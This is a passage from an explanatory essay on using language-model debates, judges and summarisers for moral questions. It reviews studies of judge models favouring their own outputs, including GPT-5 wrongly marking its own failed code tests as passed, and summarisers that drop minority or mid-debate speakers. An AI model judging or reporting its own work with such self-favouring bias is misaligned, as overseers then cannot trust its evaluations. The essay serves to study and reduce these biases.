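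Adjusting for human ratings of quality did not remove the preference, although the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. The true preference may be larger, because the judge picked a different winner in 55% of the pairs when the order changed, and those reversals count equally for both sides. Among pairs with a consistent winner, the preference was 21 points, but these pairs are not a random sample.

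### Measuring quality separately

A study with only one judge needs an outside standard of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdicts of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call these the gold judgments, and their measure of self-preference, the DBG score, is the difference between the judge's verdicts and the gold judgments:

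DBG = E[σ(*δ* + *b*)] − E[σ(*δ*)]

The first term is how often the judge picks its own response, and the second is how often the gold judges pick that response. *δ* is the quality gap between the responses, *b* is the judge's bias, and σ turns their sum into a probability. E is the average over all prompts. If the judge has no bias, the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models on general instructions, translation and questions that invite common misconceptions. In one comparison on general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B's, while the Llama judge gave Qwen's responses 50.0%. A crossed design would show this 2.3-point gap but not which judge caused it. The gold judges gave Qwen's responses 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 points.

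Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that larger models had less self-preference. With Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, the DBG score was 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. But a high score can also come from poor judgment. If a small model's responses deserve to win 8% of the time and it chooses at random, it will pick its own responses 50% of the time and score 42 points without preferring them.

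The gold judgments are also imperfect. On 100 instructions, one model won 66% of the time in the gold judgments and 63% in the human ratings, but the two agreed on the winner in only 74 cases. Gold judgments may therefore be good enough for an average over many debates, but not for deciding whether a judge was biased in the nurse's case. On a moral question, the gold judges would also bring their own moral leanings.

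A different group, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), used mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with known answers in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, so they didn't need gold judges. Eleven models compared their own responses with those of seven others. They call a judge's choice of its own response legitimate if that response is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true.

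When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to do so. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models generally gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to favour the wrong answers they did give.

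Both figures can be high at once. Suppose one model solves 96 of 100 problems, another solves only the remaining four, and the first model picks its own answer every time except on one of those four. It is right in 96 of the 99 cases where it picks its own answer (97%), but it also picks its own answer in three of the four cases where that answer is wrong (75%).

Choosing one's own wrong answer is not necessarily self-preference, though. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may make it again while judging, and accept the same wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If *s* is the probability that the judge chooses an answer over the better one, self-preference is

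Δ*s* = *s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer)

They repeated the experiments from four earlier papers, including both 2025 studies, and about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared on average. Roughly half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On general instructions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model chose its own inferior response with an average probability of 49.8%, but it was no more likely to choose its own inferior response than another model's. The 32-billion-parameter model chose its own 22.3% of the time, and 11.9 percentage points of that remained after the same comparison. The larger model therefore showed more self-preference, although the smaller one had seemed more biased.

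The replacement answer could be wrong in a different way from the judge's, so the judge might still have favoured its own answer because it agreed with what that answer said. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, the results were similar but less precise. Agreement with the answer therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining preference.

Researchers could adapt this test to the nurse's debate without deciding who is right. They would replace X's argument for reporting with one that another model wrote using the same reasons, and leave Y's argument unchanged. If the X judge still ruled for reporting, its verdict would not depend on X having written the argument. If the judge switched sides, they would need to check that the replacement was as good as the original, perhaps by asking judges unrelated to either model.

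Newer models also show self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges check whether responses met a list of specific requirements. For programming tasks, each requirement was a test that the code had to pass. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had written it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

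GPT-5 still gave the correct verdict on 97% of the tests, so a large ratio can come from a small number of mistakes. It may also have missed the same bug while writing the code and while judging it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective requirements, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.9, which shows no sign of self-preference. The bias was greater for requirements about communication than for those about accuracy. Pombal and colleagues had no answer key for these conversations, so they used a majority of five judge models instead.

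None of these studies tested moral arguments. If self-preference is greater where quality is harder to define, as the HealthBench results suggest, it could be greater in moral debates than in mathematics. But a judge's agreement with its own model's moral opinions could produce the same pattern.

### The familiarity account

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own text because it is easy for them to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. If a response has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, its perplexity is

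PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean the text was less predictable to the model. A model's own responses usually have low perplexity for it, because it generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability.

Wataoka and colleagues first compared eight judges with human votes on chatbot conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest of any judge.

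This gap probably overstates GPT-4's self-preference. People had preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the pairs, so some of the votes against it may have been mistakes or matters of taste. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one immediately, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 chose its own. GPT-4 may have recognised its own style, or it may favour responses that state an assistant's limits.

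One test of the familiarity account compared how often judges and people chose the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to the judge. Most of the judges favoured it more strongly than people did. For four of the six models tested, this preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses, which suggests that predictability matters more than authorship. GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, could not be tested because its perplexity values were unavailable.

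The crossed study by Awuni and colleagues supports part of the account. Text from the judge's own model family had a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, but the remaining preference was still statistically significant.

This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because clear writing, for example, may be both easier to predict and better. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both responses in the same style reduced self-preference without eliminating it, which also suggests that style is only part of the explanation. A stronger test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

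If judges favour predictable text, this could affect moral debates even when both debaters use the judge's own model. "Patients have a right to know" is a common phrase, so a model can probably predict it easily. An argument that the duty to disclose belongs to the hospital and not to the nurse is less common and may have a higher perplexity. The judge would then favour the conventional argument, whoever wrote it. None of the perplexity studies tested this.

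### One model in every role

Liang and colleagues recommend using either the same model for every role or a different model for the judge than for the debaters. They did not test either arrangement as a way to reduce bias, and none of their mixed debates used a third model as the judge.

If one base model plays every role, self-preference can't favour a side, because the judge's own model wrote both arguments. The verdicts may still be lopsided. When GPT-4 played every role in the 2023 debates, the judge chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times. The study attributes this to the negative side correcting the affirmative side's mistakes, but the negative side may also have benefited from speaking last.

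Opinions shared by the judge and debaters are the greater problem on a moral question. If the base model favours reporting the error, the debater assigned to argue against reporting may argue weakly or drift toward the model's view, as the partisans did in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study. The judge is likely to share that view. Using one model throughout prevents the judge from favouring its own model's arguments over another's, but also makes disagreement with that model less likely.

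Self-preference could still affect such a debate without favouring either side. In Liang and colleagues' framework, the judge ends the debate once it finds a correct solution. A judge that overrates all of its own model's text might end the debate before anyone has answered an important objection. The judge could also be unfair to a human participant, such as a real nurse who joined the simulated panel.

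Using a different model as the judge avoids these problems only if that model is unrelated to the debaters' models. Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that it should at least come from another family. Even that may not be enough, since models from different companies can have similar training data, or one may have been trained on another's output. If the debaters use two different models, the judge's model may resemble one more than the other.

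For most moral debates, it is sensible to use one model for both debaters and a judge from another model family. Self-preference then can't favour either side, and the judge's opinions are less likely to match the debaters'. The judge should also be capable enough for the task, since translation scores fell when the weaker Vicuna judged GPT-3.5 debaters. The judge's moral leanings can still decide the verdict, so researchers also need to record its verdict before the debate.

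Developers who want a wider range of opinion may prefer debaters that use different models. If the developers assign the positions, they can have the models swap sides and use a judge from a third family. If the debaters choose their own positions, swapping would make them argue for positions they didn't choose, but each debater's model can still judge the transcript. Suppose model X argues for reporting the error and model Y argues against it. If both models, acting as judges, rule for reporting, self-preference can't explain the result, because Y has ruled against its own side.

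## What is lost when a model summarises or merges the debate?

A summariser can change what readers think the outcome of a debate was, even without giving a verdict, because most of them read only the summary. Suppose six personas discuss whether the nurse should report her colleague's error, and four end up against it. The summariser might write that the panel opposed reporting because staff who fear punishment hide their mistakes. That is accurate, but it leaves out the two who disagreed, so a reader would probably assume the panel was unanimous. Another summariser might give four sentences to the patient's right to know and one to the majority's reasons, which makes the losing side look stronger. A third might write that the panel recommended an anonymous register of errors, a compromise that none of the personas proposed.

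When a judge overrides a majority, anyone who knows the debaters' final positions can see the conflict. A misleading summary is harder to catch, because it is often the reader's only account of those positions.

### Two panels with the same result

Zohny's ADEPT panels show how much a short and accurate summary can leave out. Zohny built ADEPT to set out the competing justifications for a policy rather than find a consensus. In the test case, a fictional English health authority expects 58 patients to need ventilators within 72 hours but has only 32. A panel of six personas has to recommend one of four rules.

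1. Give the ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term, reassess them every 48 hours, and allow staff to move a ventilator to someone else if a patient's score worsens past a threshold.
2. Rank patients by the same survival score. If several tie for the last ventilator, draw lots, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
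3. Allocate each ventilator once, by the initial score, and never withdraw it to give it to another patient.
4. Follow the first rule, but add a point to the score of essential workers.

OpenAI's o3 played every persona. Each persona's prompt set out its guiding principle, the questions it would ask, its criteria for deciding and the kinds of argument it should avoid. The personas made opening statements, replied to one another and then voted by secret ballot, giving reasons. A program counted the votes. After the count, another model, which Zohny calls a neutral summariser, wrote a one-page summary.

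Zohny ran one debate with each of two panels. Four personas sat on both panels, and the other two places went to different personas each time. The table shows which rule each persona voted for.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | 2 | 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | 1 | 2 |
| Consequentialist | 1 | 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | 2 | 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | 2 | not present |
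| Care ethicist | 2 | not present |
| Deontologist | not present | 3 |
| Legal arbiter | not present | 2 |

Both panels chose the second rule by four votes to two, so a one-line summary would report the same result twice. Yet three of the four continuing personas changed their votes, and only the disability-rights advocate belonged to both majorities. (Zohny's abstract puts the number of continuing personas who changed position at four, but the votes show three.)

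The dissenters in the first panel wanted staff to be able to move ventilators from one patient to another, while those in the second wanted an explicit ban on doing so. A hospital told only that two members dissented would not know whether they had found the chosen rule too strict or too permissive.

The reasons for the majority's choice changed as well. In the first debate, the care ethicist argued that routine withdrawal would damage trust between patients, families and staff. In the second, the legal arbiter argued that no English legal authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to give it to someone else. The consequentialist initially calculated that the first rule would save six to nine more people than fixed allocation. In the second debate, it accepted slightly fewer survivors in return for more public trust, less legal risk and fewer staff resignations. Zohny points out that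 it never explained how it had quantified these benefits.

The new members may not have caused all of these changes. Zohny ran each panel only once, with a setting that lets the model's answers vary, so the same six personas might have voted differently in a second run. The repeated result is no more certain, since Zohny suggests that both majorities may reflect a tendency in o3 to favour options that seem fair or uncontroversial.

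Even a person's summary can mislead. In the abstract, Zohny describes the winning policy as "a lottery system weighted for clinical need and fairness", but the rule allocates ventilators almost entirely by survival score and uses the lottery only to break a tie for the last one. Zohny also writes there that the policy avoids withdrawing ventilators for reallocation. The personas assumed that the second rule forbade such withdrawals, but nothing in its wording does.

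A reader can check some of this against the recorded votes, which show whether the summary names the right rule, gives the right count and identifies the dissenters. The written reasons for each vote also let the reader check the summary's account of why the majority won. The summariser runs after the vote, so it can't influence the personas.

But a ballot with four options also leaves out proposals. In the first debate, the intensive-care nurse proposed a longer trial of treatment, five to seven days, with adjustments for disabled patients. The disability-rights advocate proposed recalibrated scores and a lottery as the main method of allocation. Neither proposal appears in the vote count, so a reader would need the transcript to tell whether the summary had dropped a good idea.

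Zohny did not test the summariser. The paper's account of the arguments comes from an initial analysis by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Zohny checked against the transcripts. Some of the personas' claims were false. For example, the care ethicist cited studies inaccurately. A summariser that faithfully repeated these citations would still misinform the reader.

### Which opinions disappear

Studies of real deliberation give better evidence about summarisers, because researchers can compare the summaries with what people wrote or said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. All participants lived in the United States.

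The researchers had five models write 750 such summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on a question, then rated a summary of other people's opinions on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers. The researchers then trained a small judge model on these ratings to score many more summaries from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

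To test how well summaries represent minority opinions, researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The summaries were worse at representing participants who said yes than at representing everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

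People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that differed in content from the others. One participant, for instance, welcomed tariffs because they restarted conversations about race. Summaries represented these unusual opinions less well too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The two methods identified groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%. Many of those who thought they were in a minority had fairly common opinions or were unsure.

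These gaps are small but not negligible, since the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by only about 0.07. The judge model may account for part of them. If its training data contained few unusual opinions, it might give them low scores whatever the summary contained, and comparing against the random groups would not detect this. Any short summary of 1,000 opinions also has to leave some out.

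A summariser of a simulated panel has much less reason to leave out a minority view. If two of six personas favour reporting the error, they make up a third of the panel, and one sentence is enough to include them. The summary is probably more likely to omit an unusual reason within the majority. One of the four who oppose reporting might argue that the duty to tell the patient belongs to the hospital. A summariser that attributes all four votes to the fear that mistakes will be hidden would report the vote correctly but omit that argument.

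The researchers suggest training summarisers to cover a wider range of views, perhaps using their judge model to provide the reward, but did not test this. Giving the models more opinions improved scores only up to about 100 opinions.

### Who speaks, and when

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied spoken debates, which are closer to simulated ones because each argument belongs to a named speaker. They used 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. Each debate came in two versions, the official English translation and the original languages. Five models summarised each version in four ways, producing 2,000 summaries.

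Standard measures of summary quality are poor at detecting when a summary attributes positions to the wrong people, because they compare the summary with the debate as a whole. In a made-up example, John supports spending more money on doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste. A summary that swaps their positions still scores 0.72 on one common measure, because it contains nearly all the right words. A faithful summary scores 0.79 and an accurate paraphrase scores 0.62.

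Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave another model, Qwen3, only the summary, had it reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared each reconstruction with the original speech. Under this method, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the faithful one 0.77. Three people checked Qwen3's work for 30 speakers and judged it accurate in 96% of their checks.

When a model summarised the whole debate at once, a speaker's place in the order affected how well the summary represented them. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and often ignored those in the middle completely. GPT-5 showed much less of this bias. To measure it, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores. If *x* is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end, and *μ* is the expected score, the curve for Claude Sonnet 4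 is

logit(*μ*) = −0.174 − 4.410*x* + 3.311*x*²

This gives an expected score of 0.46 at the start of the debate, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end.

The simplest remedy, instructing the model to give equal attention to all speakers, did not reduce the bias in any of the five models. Summarising in stages worked better. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, any proposals and a few quotations. It then combined these notes into a summary of the debate. In a longer version, it wrote separate summaries of the positions, issues, arguments and proposals from all the speeches, then combined those four summaries.

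| How Claude Sonnet 4 summarised the debate | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| In stages, longer version | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

These figures come from the fitted curves. The longer version more than halved the gap between the start and the middle, but partly because the earliest speakers fared worse.

Summaries also represented left-of-centre speakers more fully than others, most clearly in the Claude models. With Phi-4, this difference appeared only after the staged method had reduced the effect of speaking order, because the original summaries had left out too many speakers of every party. The advantage arose mainly because the summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. The models did not misrepresent other speakers more often. The analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for the length or clarity of the speeches,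 so political leaning may not be the whole explanation. Summarising in stages removed neither this difference nor a similar disadvantage for speakers of less widely used languages.

If moral leanings work the same way, a summariser that favours reporting the error could skew the summary without misquoting anyone. It could include two of the reasons given by the patient's advocates but only one given by their opponents. Every sentence would be true, so checking the summary for false statements would not reveal the imbalance.

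Developers of simulated debates could apply the same remedy by having the summariser make notes on each persona before combining them, and by changing the speaking order between runs. To apply the same test, they could give a different model only the summary, ask it what each persona concluded and why, and compare its answers with the ballot and the recorded reasons. If that model can't tell that the virtue ethicist dissented, the summary has left that out.

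### Merging answers or choosing one

A model that merges several answers may also produce a worse answer than its sources. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) compared merging answers with choosing one. Their 42 tasks included coding, mathematics, science and creative writing. Six concerned ethics and policy, including ventilator triage, organ allocation and the export of autonomous weapons.

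Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every task independently, without debating. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet merge the three answers into one, had a panel of three judge models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3) choose the best, or had the three models that wrote them vote. The same panel compared the result with an answer Claude Opus had written alone. A win rate of 50% means the judges found the two equally good.

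| How the three answers became one | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges chose the best | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| The three models voted | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet merged them | 17.9% | 31.2% |

Maryanskyy and colleagues report that the merged answers lost to the single model's answer 82% of the time, but this figure counts ties as half a win, so the share of outright losses may be lower. The panel as a whole did not prefer the merged answer on any of the 42 tasks. Choosing one answer beat merging answers in all seven categories, including ethics and policy.

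The original judges had a conflict of interest because they scored answers they had chosen. Two independent judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, did not help choose the answers and found a smaller difference in the same direction. A third independent judge rated nearly every comparison a tie, so the researchers left it out of these figures. No people rated the answers. Maryanskyy and colleagues warn that model judges may agree less with people on ethics and creative writing than on analytical tasks.

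Their explanation is that merging wastes the best answer. If *M* is the average quality of the answers and *O* is the average quality of the best answer to each task, the expected quality of the final answer is

*Q* = *sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*

Here *s* measures how well the system identifies the best answer, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. Using several models is better than using the strongest one alone, whose quality is *μ*, only if *s* is greater than

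*s*\* = (*μ* − *M*)/(*O* − *M*)

Suppose the three answers average 7 out of 10, the best of the three averages 9, and the strongest model alone averages 8. The threshold is then (8 − 7)/(9 − 7), or 0.5. With a good judge (*s* = 0.8), the chosen answers would average 8.6. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that merging is no better than a random choice, which would give 7, a point below the strongest model alone. The poor results for merging fit this assumption but do not prove it.

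Another possible explanation is that Claude Sonnet wrote every merged answer, while Claude Opus, generally the more capable model, wrote the answers they were compared with. The choice of aggregator made a large difference in the Mixture-of-Agents study, where merging answers did better than choosing one. That study merged answers over several layers, whereas Maryanskyy and colleagues merged them only once and acknowledge that repeated merging may work better.

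The results also don't show that a moral debate should end with the choice of one answer, because the judges assessed the quality of the answers, not whether they represented everyone who had contributed. If a judge picks the best of six personas' statements on the nurse's case, the other five are discarded. A merged statement may represent the panel more fairly even if it is less well written.

### Statements that people vote on

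Merging has worked best when people could vote on statements drawn from their own opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. UK residents, usually in groups of five, gave their opinions on public policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

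The Habermas Machine consists of two models, both trained from DeepMind's Chinchilla. It works as follows.

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The first model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. The second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, as if the participants had held an election, and selects the statements to show them.
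5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The machine drafts and selects revised statements in the same way. The participants rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The participants choose the winning statement, but only from those the machine has written.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each as a mediator, and offered the mediators a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected the ratings. But the machine's statements still received stronger endorsement when the researchers adjusted for length.

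The critiques also made a difference. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have done so because it came later and they had put more work into it, so another experiment included some revised statements that didn't reflect the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the ones that did.

The findings on minority views are mixed. A separate group of 155 people judged that the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better than the human mediators' did, but found no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. Tessler and colleagues also compared the texts numerically and found that successful statements had incorporated dissenting opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first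 statements gave the minority weight in proportion to its size and the revised ones gave it more, possibly because dissenters had more to object to in their critiques.

Support for the majority's position nevertheless rose after deliberation. A minority can therefore have more influence on the wording of a statement while losing members to the other side. The researchers attribute the change to the deliberation, not to bias in the machine. They found similar results when they repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly whose participants matched the UK population demographically.

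According to the 2026 account, the simulated election increased people's endorsement more than any other part of the system. Its voting rule can also determine whether the group gets a compromise. Suppose five people discuss the nurse's case and the machine drafts three statements. These invented figures show how strongly each person would endorse each statement, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Three people | Two people |
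|---|---|---|
| Report the error | 7 | 1 |
| Record it in an anonymous register | 4 | 4 |
| Do not report it | 1 | 7 |

Reporting the error wins when the statements are compared in pairs, beating each of the others by three votes to two. It also has the highest average, at 4.6, compared with 4 for the register and 3.4 for not reporting. But if only the least satisfied person counts, the register wins, even though it is nobody's first choice. Tessler and colleagues present being able to choose the rule as an advantage, since a group could decide how much to protect its minorities, but it also gives whoever picks the rule a say in the outcome.

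The machine's success doesn't carry over directly to simulated debates. A human participant can compare a statement with an opinion they held before the machine wrote anything, but a persona has no such independent opinion and may run on the same base model as the summariser. So although the personas in Cooper and Velásquez's debates almost always accepted the moderator's second proposal, their votes are weaker evidence of fairness than the same votes from people.

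Critics also question whether a group should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes several objections from the previous year. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together, and that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already implies a view of what deliberation is for. A *Communications of the ACM* blog post, *Computation and Deliberation*, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

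*Toward building deliberative digital media* discusses an earlier DeepMind system and warns that showing people a consensus statement may be "leading the witness". In the Habermas Machine, people write their opinions before they see any statement, which limits this risk until they start to revise their views. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If everyone in the group wrongly believed that the nurse had a legal duty to stay silent, the machine could produce a popular statement based on that mistake.

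*Habermolt* (2026) describes two alternatives to reducing a debate to one statement. Pol.is, a platform for public consultation, has people vote on one another's statements and groups those who vote alike, which shows where they disagree. Another method selects a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. For the six personas discussing the nurse's case, such a set might contain one statement in favour of reporting and two against, one about hidden mistakes and the other about the hospital's own duty to tell the patient. The hospital would see both the split over reporting and the disagreement within the majority.

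## What does hiding information from the judge achieve?

In blind judging, developers withhold information such as which model wrote an argument, so the judge can't favour the argument because of its author's name. They can also even out features they can't hide, such as argument length. In the nurse's debate, they might remove the debaters' names, give both sides the same number of words and have another model rewrite both arguments in one style. The judge would still read that the patient has a right to know, and it may have been inclined to agree or disagree with that before the debate began.

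| Hidden or evened out | Bias this can reduce | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The author's model | Favouring a model by name, including the judge's own | Favouring writing that resembles the judge's own |
| The persona's name | Deferring to a title such as "professor of ethics", or distrusting a label such as "utilitarian" | Favouring or opposing the persona's moral position |
| Speaking position | Favouring whoever comes first or last | Favouring a side for its length, style or opinion |
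| Length | Verbosity bias | Favouring positions that need few words |
| Writing style | Favouring familiar wording or formatting | Favouring opinions the judge shares |

Some information is hard to hide from the judge. Deleting a persona's name from the top of a speech achieves little if the speech begins "As a nurse, I have seen this happen". Deleting every name also makes the debate harder to follow, because one debater who repeats a point in three rounds may look like three debaters who agree. Neutral labels such as "Speaker 1" avoid this problem if each debater keeps the same label throughout. Researchers can't hide speaking position, because the judge has to read the arguments in some order, but they can have the judge read both orders and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes.

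Developers can also hide how many debaters support each side by showing the judge one statement per side. A judge that tends to follow the larger group would then have no count to rely on. But the model that writes those statements may leave out a minority's reasons.

A summariser usually needs the names. If a hospital wants to know what the nurses and the patients on its simulated panel concluded, it can't use a report without names. Developers can withhold the names from the judge and restore them in the report.

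### The moral content stays visible

Suppose a debater with a utilitarian persona argues against reporting the error, and developers delete the word "utilitarian" from the transcript. The judge still receives this argument: "If he loses his job, other nurses will hide their mistakes, and those mistakes will harm more patients than the truth would help." A judge that is biased against utilitarians may now evaluate the argument more fairly. But a judge that puts duties before consequences will still give it little weight, because the argument still relies on consequences.

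Developers can't hide the reasoning without removing the argument. If they replaced each claim with a symbol, the judge could check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but it couldn't decide the question the debaters disagree about, whether the danger of hidden mistakes outweighs the patient's right to know.

Researchers can measure how much a label matters by showing the judge the same argument three times, attributed to a utilitarian, to an intensive-care nurse and to no one. If the verdict changes, the label affected it, and hiding the label would help. If the judge returns its prior verdict all three times, hiding the label would probably make no difference.

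### Removing names from a debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025, *When Identity Skews Debate*) tested the effect of removing only the names, but with debaters rather than a judge. Five copies of one model answered questions from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In each later round, every copy read its own previous answer and one other copy's, then answered again. The ordinary prompt labelled one answer as the copy's own and the other as a peer's, and the anonymous prompt omitted these labels.

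Choi and colleagues counted how often the debater switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy) when the two answers differed. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, conformity exceeded obstinacy by 0.608 with the labels and by 0.024 without them. The model apparently deferred to the peer's answer largely because it came from someone else. Most other combinations of model and test also showed more conformity than obstinacy, although Mistral-7B favoured its own answers on a set of arithmetic problems.

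Their explanation separates what a debater believes from whose answer it is reading. Let *a* be the weight the debater's beliefs give to its own answer and *b* the weight they give to the peer's. Reading the two answers adds *w*<sub>self</sub> to the first and *w*<sub>peer</sub> to the second. If *S* is the total weight on all possible answers afterward, then

conformity − obstinacy = [(*b* − *a*) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>self</sub>)] / *S*

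Removing the labels makes *w*<sub>peer</sub> and *w*<sub>self</sub> equal, so the second difference disappears. The first difference, which comes from belief, remains.

For example, suppose a debater's beliefs give a weight of 3 to its own answer, reporting the error, and 2 to the peer's answer, not reporting it. With labels, it adds 1 to its own answer and 4 to the peer's, for totals of 4 and 6, so it switches 60% of the time. Without labels, it adds 2.5 to each, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5, so it switches 45% of the time. It no longer defers to the peer, so its own beliefs determine which answer it is more likely to choose.

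In the experiment, belief had little effect on the average because all the debaters were copies of one model. Any copy could have given either answer, so the differences in belief cancelled out over many debates. A judge's moral leaning doesn't cancel out, because it favours the same answer each time. Removing names therefore probably can't make a judge with a firm opinion neutral, however well it worked for these debaters.

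Keeping the debaters anonymous to one another may still make their final majority more informative to the judge, because fewer of them would defer to their peers.

### Recognising unlabelled text

A judge may recognise its own writing even without a name attached. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five models, ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained its choice. It then judged pairs of unlabelled answers, one correct and one wrong, in both orders. Mahbub and Feng discarded any judgment that changed with the order.

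Each judge also had to identify, in a separate prompt, which of the two answers it had written. When a judge's own answer was wrong, it tended to prefer the answer it identified as its own, with a correlation of 0.63. This doesn't prove that recognition caused the preference, because a judge that repeats its original error might both prefer the wrong answer and label it as its own.

Mahbub and Feng therefore had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often, and chose them less often when those answers were wrong. In a check of 500 examples, human raters found the altered and original versions equal in quality. The same replacements had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers. Both results suggest that the synonyms worked by making the judge's text harder to recognise, not by making it worse.

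The researchers also tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges recognised their own answers more often and favoured their own wrong answers more, even though the paraphrasing should have removed the clues in the wording. With the styles matched, they apparently judged by content and chose the answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating self-preference completely would require separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct.

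The judge rewrote only the rival's answer, and in its own style, so this result doesn't show that all paraphrasing fails. A more natural remedy is to have an unrelated model rewrite both answers. When Chen, Wang and colleagues gave both responses the same style, self-preference fell but did not disappear.

Mahbub and Feng also tested whether a judge's preference for its own writing style could outweigh its belief in its own answer. They had the judge write an explanation for the rival's correct answer, while the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong answer. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer, while the two weaker judges became less accurate. A strong judge can therefore sometimes be drawn away from its original answer by an explanation in its own style. If the same holds for moral debates, a judge built on model X might abandon its prior verdict when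 X argues for the other side, even if the transcript doesn't identify the debaters.

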